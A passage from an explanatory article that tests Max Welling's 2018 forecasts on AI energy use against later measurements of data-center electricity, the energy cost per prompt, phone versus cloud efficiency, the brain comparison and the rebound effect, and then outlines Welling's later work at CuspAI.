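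Power does matter where heat is the limit, as in a phone. An iPhone 16 Pro running a compressed 4-billion-parameter model drew 9.5 watts, compared with 240 watts for an M4 Max. The phone took 37 seconds per question instead of 3.5 and answered 38% correctly instead of 44.5%, but its accuracy per joule was still twice as high. Its advantage per watt was about 7 times according to the study, although the accuracy and power listed there imply about 22. A maximum wattage would describe the phone's limit better than accuracy per watt, since a chip that overheats the phone is unusable however accurate its answers are.

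Measuring intelligence by energy does not automatically favor small devices, in which Qualcomm has an interest. In these results, the phone was more efficient by this measure than the M4 Max, but the M4 Max was less efficient than data-center chips, which can also process questions from many users together.

Models compared on accuracy per joule still need to meet a minimum level of performance. On GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants that use tools, MiniMax-M2.5 solved 16.4% and used 7,310 joules per task on the H100s. Qwen3-30B solved 8.6% and used 1,000 joules per task, so its accuracy per joule was almost four times higher. Someone who needs the harder tasks done would still choose MiniMax-M2.5.

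### Where the measurements stop

Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured only the chip's energy use, leaving out training, cooling and the rest of the computer. Their power-measurement software can be off by 10–15%. For most comparisons they ran one question at a time, which Graphcore Research criticized as nothing like a real data center. The test with 64 questions at once shows how much that choice can affect the results.

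Their data support one of Welling's practical recommendations, to use fewer bits. Cutting Qwen3-14B from 16 bits to 4 reduced its energy use 3.2-fold, while its accuracy on a test of graduate-level knowledge fell from 54.5% to 49.0%. The 4-bit version still scored slightly higher than a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family at 16 bits.

Standard ways to measure energy exist. Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite MLPerf Power, a benchmark with common rules for measuring the power use of machine-learning systems, from tiny sensors to data centers. But buyers and researchers may not rank models by such measurements. The 2022 finding that most papers report only accuracy is too old to show whether the leading leaderboards of 2026 rank models by energy, by cost or by score alone.

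## How have the 2018 forecasts held up, and what has Welling said since?

Two of the forecasts on the Qualcomm slides were for 2025, and both were far too high. Networks did not reach 100 trillion parameters, and data centers did not use 20% of the world's electricity. Welling's premises about cost, small devices and the brain have no date, but newer measurements make it possible to check them too.

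### Networks of 100 trillion parameters

The largest networks had to become about 2.3 times larger every year to grow from 137 billion parameters in 2017 to the projected 100 trillion in 2025. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, was among the largest language models of that year with a published size. It has about 1 trillion parameters, 1% of the projection, which implies growth of only about 1.3 times a year.

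The companies behind the leading closed models do not publish the models' sizes. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, could report only that OpenAI's GPT-4o "is believed" to use about 100 billion parameters at a time. A secret model with 100 trillion parameters is possible but unlikely, because even at 4 bits per parameter it would take up 50,000 gigabytes of memory. The leading AI processors of 2023 had less than 150 gigabytes each, according to the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (IEA, 2026), so the model would fill more than 300 of them.

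The chart's axis is labeled "energy consumption", so the forecast also has to be checked against energy use, which parameter counts predict poorly. In the IEA's comparison, a Qwen3 model that uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters at a time took about 0.31 watt-hours to generate a text, while a 70-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters every time took 0.05. Energy use was not proportional to either the total number of parameters or the number in use.

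Chips improved about as fast as the earlier estimate of a ceiling assumed. The IEA finds that leading AI processors gained roughly 30–40% in performance per watt each year over the past decade, or 8 to 15 times over eight years, compared with 16 times in the estimate. The estimate also assumed networks would grow 730-fold, but published sizes grew only about sevenfold. If energy per answer rose in proportion to parameters, it would have fallen between 2017 and 2025 instead of rising 46-fold as estimated.

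### Data centers and the grid

Qualcomm took the 20% figure from a 2017 forecast by Anders Andrae, and the slide says only that data centers "could" use that much. Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA, or slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity. A 20% share would have been over 6,000 terawatt-hours.

Most of that electricity did not go to AI. The IEA expects data centers built mainly for AI to use about 465 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025, so they used at most 155 terawatt-hours in 2025, about half a percent of the world total. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that all data centers together will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of global demand.

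Data centers' electricity use is still growing fast. It rose 17% in 2025, while world electricity demand rose 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Consumption by AI-focused data centers rose 50%.

Welling had also predicted that deep learning would "hit a ceiling" in data centers, and this fits events better than the 20% forecast does. The IEA finds that data centers account for as much as 20–30% of electricity demand in some of the states and metropolitan areas where they cluster. In many places, new ones can wait five to ten years for a grid connection. In Texas, requests from large users waiting to connect, about three-quarters of them data centers, grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 gigawatts in January 2026, while the state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts. Many of these projects will never be built, but the queue shows that power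 can be scarce in one place even when data centers use a small share of the world's supply. Even where electricity is cheap, an operator who cannot get a larger connection can serve more users by getting more answers out of each kilowatt-hour.

### What an answer costs

At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the micro-dollar limit on the Qualcomm slides allows 36 joules, or 0.01 watt-hours, per answer. The chatbots that hundreds of millions of people now use exceed that limit.

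Elsworth and colleagues measured the electricity used by the machines that run Google's Gemini assistant. They included the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory beside them, spare machines kept ready for busy periods, and overhead such as cooling. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours. A narrower count, which covers mainly the active AI chips and is closer to what earlier studies measured, gives 0.10 watt-hours. Neither figure includes training.

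The table compares these results with other published figures. The cost column covers electricity alone, at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour.

| Request | Watt-hours | Joules | Electricity cost in micro-dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the 2018 slides | 0.01 | 36 | 1 |
| Text from a 70-billion-parameter model, AI chips only (IEA) | 0.05 | 180 | 5 |
| Median Gemini prompt, narrow count | 0.10 | 360 | 10 |
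| Median Gemini prompt, full count | 0.24 | 864 | 24 |
| Average ChatGPT prompt, according to OpenAI | 0.34 | 1,224 | 34 |
| Multi-step task by an AI agent with reasoning, AI chips only (IEA) | 50 | 180,000 | 5,000 |

These figures are not strictly comparable. OpenAI did not explain what its number includes. The IEA based its figures on a benchmark that runs one question at a time, whereas a busy service handles many at once. Elsworth and colleagues found that two methods of measuring the same Llama model had given results that differed by a factor of six.

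Still, the median Gemini prompt costs far more than a micro-dollar, but this did not make chatbots uneconomic. Someone who sends 100 such prompts a day uses about 0.72 kilowatt-hours of electricity a month, which costs about 7 cents. A subscription of a few dollars easily covers that. The micro-dollar limit may still hold for the services Qualcomm had in mind, such as placing advertisements.

Google also reports that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold over the year to May 2025, which implies about 8 watt-hours at the start. A second year at that pace would bring the energy cost of a prompt below a micro-dollar. That is a lot to assume from one company's account of its own product, and Google has an interest in reporting low figures.

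For a data center, the electricity bill is also small next to the price of the hardware. The IEA puts the capital cost of an advanced AI data center at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. Spread over five years of running at full power, or 43,800 hours, that comes to

$$\frac{\$40{,}000 \text{ to } \$50{,}000}{43{,}800 \text{ kWh}} \approx \$0.91 \text{ to } \$1.14 \text{ per kWh},$$

roughly ten times the price of the electricity. If the micro-dollar had to cover both, it would buy only about 3 joules. Intelligence per kilowatt-hour is therefore a poor substitute for intelligence per dollar here, though compressing a network can improve both, because it saves time on expensive chips as well as energy.

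Elsworth and colleagues at Google came close to using Welling's measure. They plotted models by the number of prompts they answer per kilowatt-hour against their score on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Gemini answered 4,167 prompts per kilowatt-hour on the full count. Because the researchers plotted the two numbers separately, they didn't have to decide how much energy a gain in quality is worth.

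### Phones or data centers

Welling expected a mixture of cloud and edge computing. Both have grown, but most of the visible investment has gone into the cloud. Large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centers, and the IEA expects another 75% increase in 2026. The IEA includes a wider move to edge devices only as a possibility in its High Efficiency Case, a scenario with lower electricity use than its central projection.

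Battery life is still one reason. A phone that needed 0.10 watt-hours per prompt, as Google's chips do on the narrow count, would empty a 15-watt-hour battery after 150 prompts. An agent task that takes 50 watt-hours would need more than three full batteries. The Intelligence per Watt study found that small models could answer most everyday chat questions locally, so battery life mainly limits heavier work, which is growing.

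Olin-Ammentorp (2025) gives another reason in *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles*: the need to process many users' questions together concentrates both power and information in data centers. A hearing aid has only one user, so its chip can't combine questions from several users.

### Is the brain still 100 times more efficient?

How the brain's energy use compares with a language model's depends on what one counts. Olin-Ammentorp, a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, first compares energy per token. A token is the piece of a word that a language model reads or writes. People converse at about 100 to 300 words a minute, or 200 to 600 tokens. A brain that runs on 20 watts uses 1,200 joules a minute, or 2 to 6 joules per token. Language models on an Nvidia A10, a graphics card already a generation old, used a similar amount or less.

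On this measure, the brain's hundredfold advantage has disappeared, but the comparison favors the machines. It includes every model that scores at least as well as what Olin-Ammentorp calls "ChatGPT-2", presumably GPT-2, a weak model from 2019. It also attributes all of the brain's energy use to conversation, although a person who is talking also sees, hears and keeps their balance.

The second comparison counts operations. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies the number of synapses by an average firing rate of 0.7 per second and divides by 20 watts, arriving at about 20 trillion operations per joule. The paper gives the number of synapses as 500 billion, but the result requires 500 trillion:

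$$\frac{500 \times 10^{12} \times 0.7 \text{ per second}}{20 \text{ watts}} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{13} \text{ operations per joule}.$$

With 100 trillion synapses, the figure the Qualcomm chart implies, the brain would reach only about 3.5 trillion. Most AI chips fall short of Olin-Ammentorp's estimate, some by many orders of magnitude, but chips that compute with 4-bit and 8-bit numbers have come much closer. The general trend in hardware also suggests the gap has narrowed. If the brain was 100 times more efficient in 2018, eight years of hardware improvement at the IEA's rate of 30–40% a year would reduce its advantage to a factor of 7 to 12.

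The brain keeps a much larger lead in learning. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that training a leading language model in 2025 took about 10²⁵ operations. At a trillion operations per joule, an assumption made here for illustration, that takes about 2.8 million kilowatt-hours. A 20-watt brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years, or about 1/800 as much. Millions of people can share one trained model, which spreads the training energy across them. But a person can learn from a single event and act differently a moment later, whereas permanently changing what a model knows usually requires more training.

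People also filter their surroundings. Olin-Ammentorp cites estimates that the senses can supply about 2 gigabytes of information per second, which the brain reduces to around 10 bits per second of deliberate action. A driver who notices an odd rumble from one wheel has done this filtering before typing a question to a chatbot. The brain therefore remains a better model for a device that must interpret its surroundings for one user than for a data center that answers typed questions.

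### The rebound effect

When a technology becomes more efficient, using it becomes cheaper and people use it more. This is the rebound effect. If the extra use outweighs the saving, total consumption rises. This is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist who described it for coal in 1865.

Suppose the price of an AI task is proportional to the energy e it takes, and that the number of tasks people want, N, depends on that price:

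$$N = k\,e^{-\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{total energy} = N e = k\,e^{1-\varepsilon}$$

Here k is a constant and ε is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. Efficiency reduces total energy use only if ε is below 1. For example, if the energy per task falls to a tenth and ε = 0.5, people run about 3 times as many tasks, and total energy falls to 32% of what it was. With ε = 1.5, they run 32 times as many tasks, and total energy more than triples.

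Wim Vanderbauwhede, writing for RIPE Labs, argues that demand for AI will probably grow faster than its efficiency, so the surest way to limit AI's energy use is to use less AI.

The figures for 2025 are consistent with this. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity. If they had used all their electricity for the same kinds of task as the year before, they would have done 15 times as much work. The number of active users at major providers roughly tripled, so that would be about five times as much work per user.

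But these numbers do not prove that efficiency caused the growth. Models also became more capable, which would have attracted users regardless of price, and part of the electricity went to training. People also moved to tasks that use more energy. The IEA says video generation, reasoning and agent tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Even at 1 watt-hour each, a high estimate, ten billion prompts a day would use under 4 terawatt-hours a year. That is less than 1% of what data centers use now, so chat alone cannot explain the planned construction.

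The rebound effect leaves most of Welling's argument intact. He argued that a service has to earn more than it costs and that a device must not overheat, and both remain true however many people use AI. He did not promise that efficient AI would lower total energy consumption. The effect does weaken any environmental case for his measure, because total energy use can rise even as intelligence per kilowatt-hour improves every year.

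The IEA also says that companies often deploy larger models than a task requires, because competition and users' expectations tend to favor extra capability. This runs against the forecast that people would soon judge AI by its efficiency.

### Welling's work since 2018

Welling does not appear to have commented publicly, in English or Dutch, on the energy use of large language models, though he has continued to write and talk about free energy, computing power and climate change.

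In his 2019 essay *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?*, Welling responded to *The Bitter Lesson*, in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods win in the long run by using ever more computing power. Welling gave built-in knowledge a larger role than Sutton did, especially where data are scarce. He discussed the same question that year on the TWIML AI podcast episode *Gauge Equivariant CNNs, Generative Models, and the Future of AI*, along with saving power through compression and quantization, according to the episode's summary. Qualcomm's AI research arm sponsored the episode.

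By 2024 Welling had left Qualcomm and was using the keynote's equation for a different purpose. In his slides *Free Energy is All You Need*, he again starts from free energy as energy minus entropy, but applies it to simulating molecules, liquids and quantum systems. Many such simulations are slow, so researchers train a neural network to imitate them with much less computation.

One line on the slides sounds like a remark about electricity: "The faster you want to generate, the more work you dissipate to the environment." It concerns diffusion models, which make images or molecules by turning random noise into a finished result step by step. Welling links them to the Crooks fluctuation theorem, from which it follows that

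$$\frac{\text{average dissipated work}}{k_B T} = \mathrm{KL}[\text{forward process}\,\|\,\text{reverse process}].$$

The faster a physical system changes, the less its path resembles the reverse process, and the more work it wastes. In a diffusion model, this "work" is a statistical quantity rather than electricity. Generating an image in fewer steps usually uses less electricity because the computer runs the network fewer times.

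Welling co-founded CuspAI, a company that uses AI to search for new materials, around mid-2024 because he was concerned about climate change. In Latent Space's *Searching the Space of All Possible Materials*, a February 2026 interview, he said that limiting warming to two degrees would require zero emissions by 2050, followed by 50 to 100 years of removing carbon dioxide from the air. He thought politics was struggling with the problem and preferred to work on the technology.

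In 2018, Welling said that AI could not improve unless Moore's law kept pace. In the interview, he said that chipmakers had "more or less" reached the limits of making components smaller and needed new materials to go further. He explained that a language model runs on a processor, which depends on materials deposited on a wafer. CuspAI has a commercial interest in this view, as Qualcomm had in the earlier one. Dina (2026), in *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push*, reports that the company raised $450 million at a valuation of $2.6 billion, and that its partners include Nvidia and the chip-equipment makers Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and Lam Research.

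When the interviewers asked about the "bitter lesson", Welling described a trade-off between data and built-in assumptions. A network designed to recognize a bottle at any angle needs less data, but a wrong assumption limits how well it can perform. He advised researchers to make sure their designs scale, unless they have very little data. This advice differs from the keynote's emphasis on shrinking networks, although a design can scale well and still be efficient.

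He also talked about his book, *Generative AI and Stochastic Thermodynamics*, which grew out of a course he taught in South Africa. It argues that generative AI and the physics of systems out of equilibrium use the same mathematics, so each field can use the other's results. In April 2026 he gave the keynote *From Physics to AI to Materials* at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference (Welling, 2026).

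That August, in the TWIML AI podcast episode *Why the Next AI Breakthrough May Come from Physics with Max Welling* (2026), he suggested that physics could inspire designs beyond today's reliance on scale, including networks that compute with waves. The episode's reading list includes Landauer's paper on the heat that computing generates, but it is unclear from the summary how the paper came up. In November the Dutch site Beste-ID published a long video interview with Welling. In *Max Welling over AI, CuspAI en de parallellen tussen AI en quantumfysica*, Baijens (2026) introduces the interview with his remark that "we are in the middle of a revolution" and lists its subjects, which include AI's opportunities and dangers, new materials and the book.
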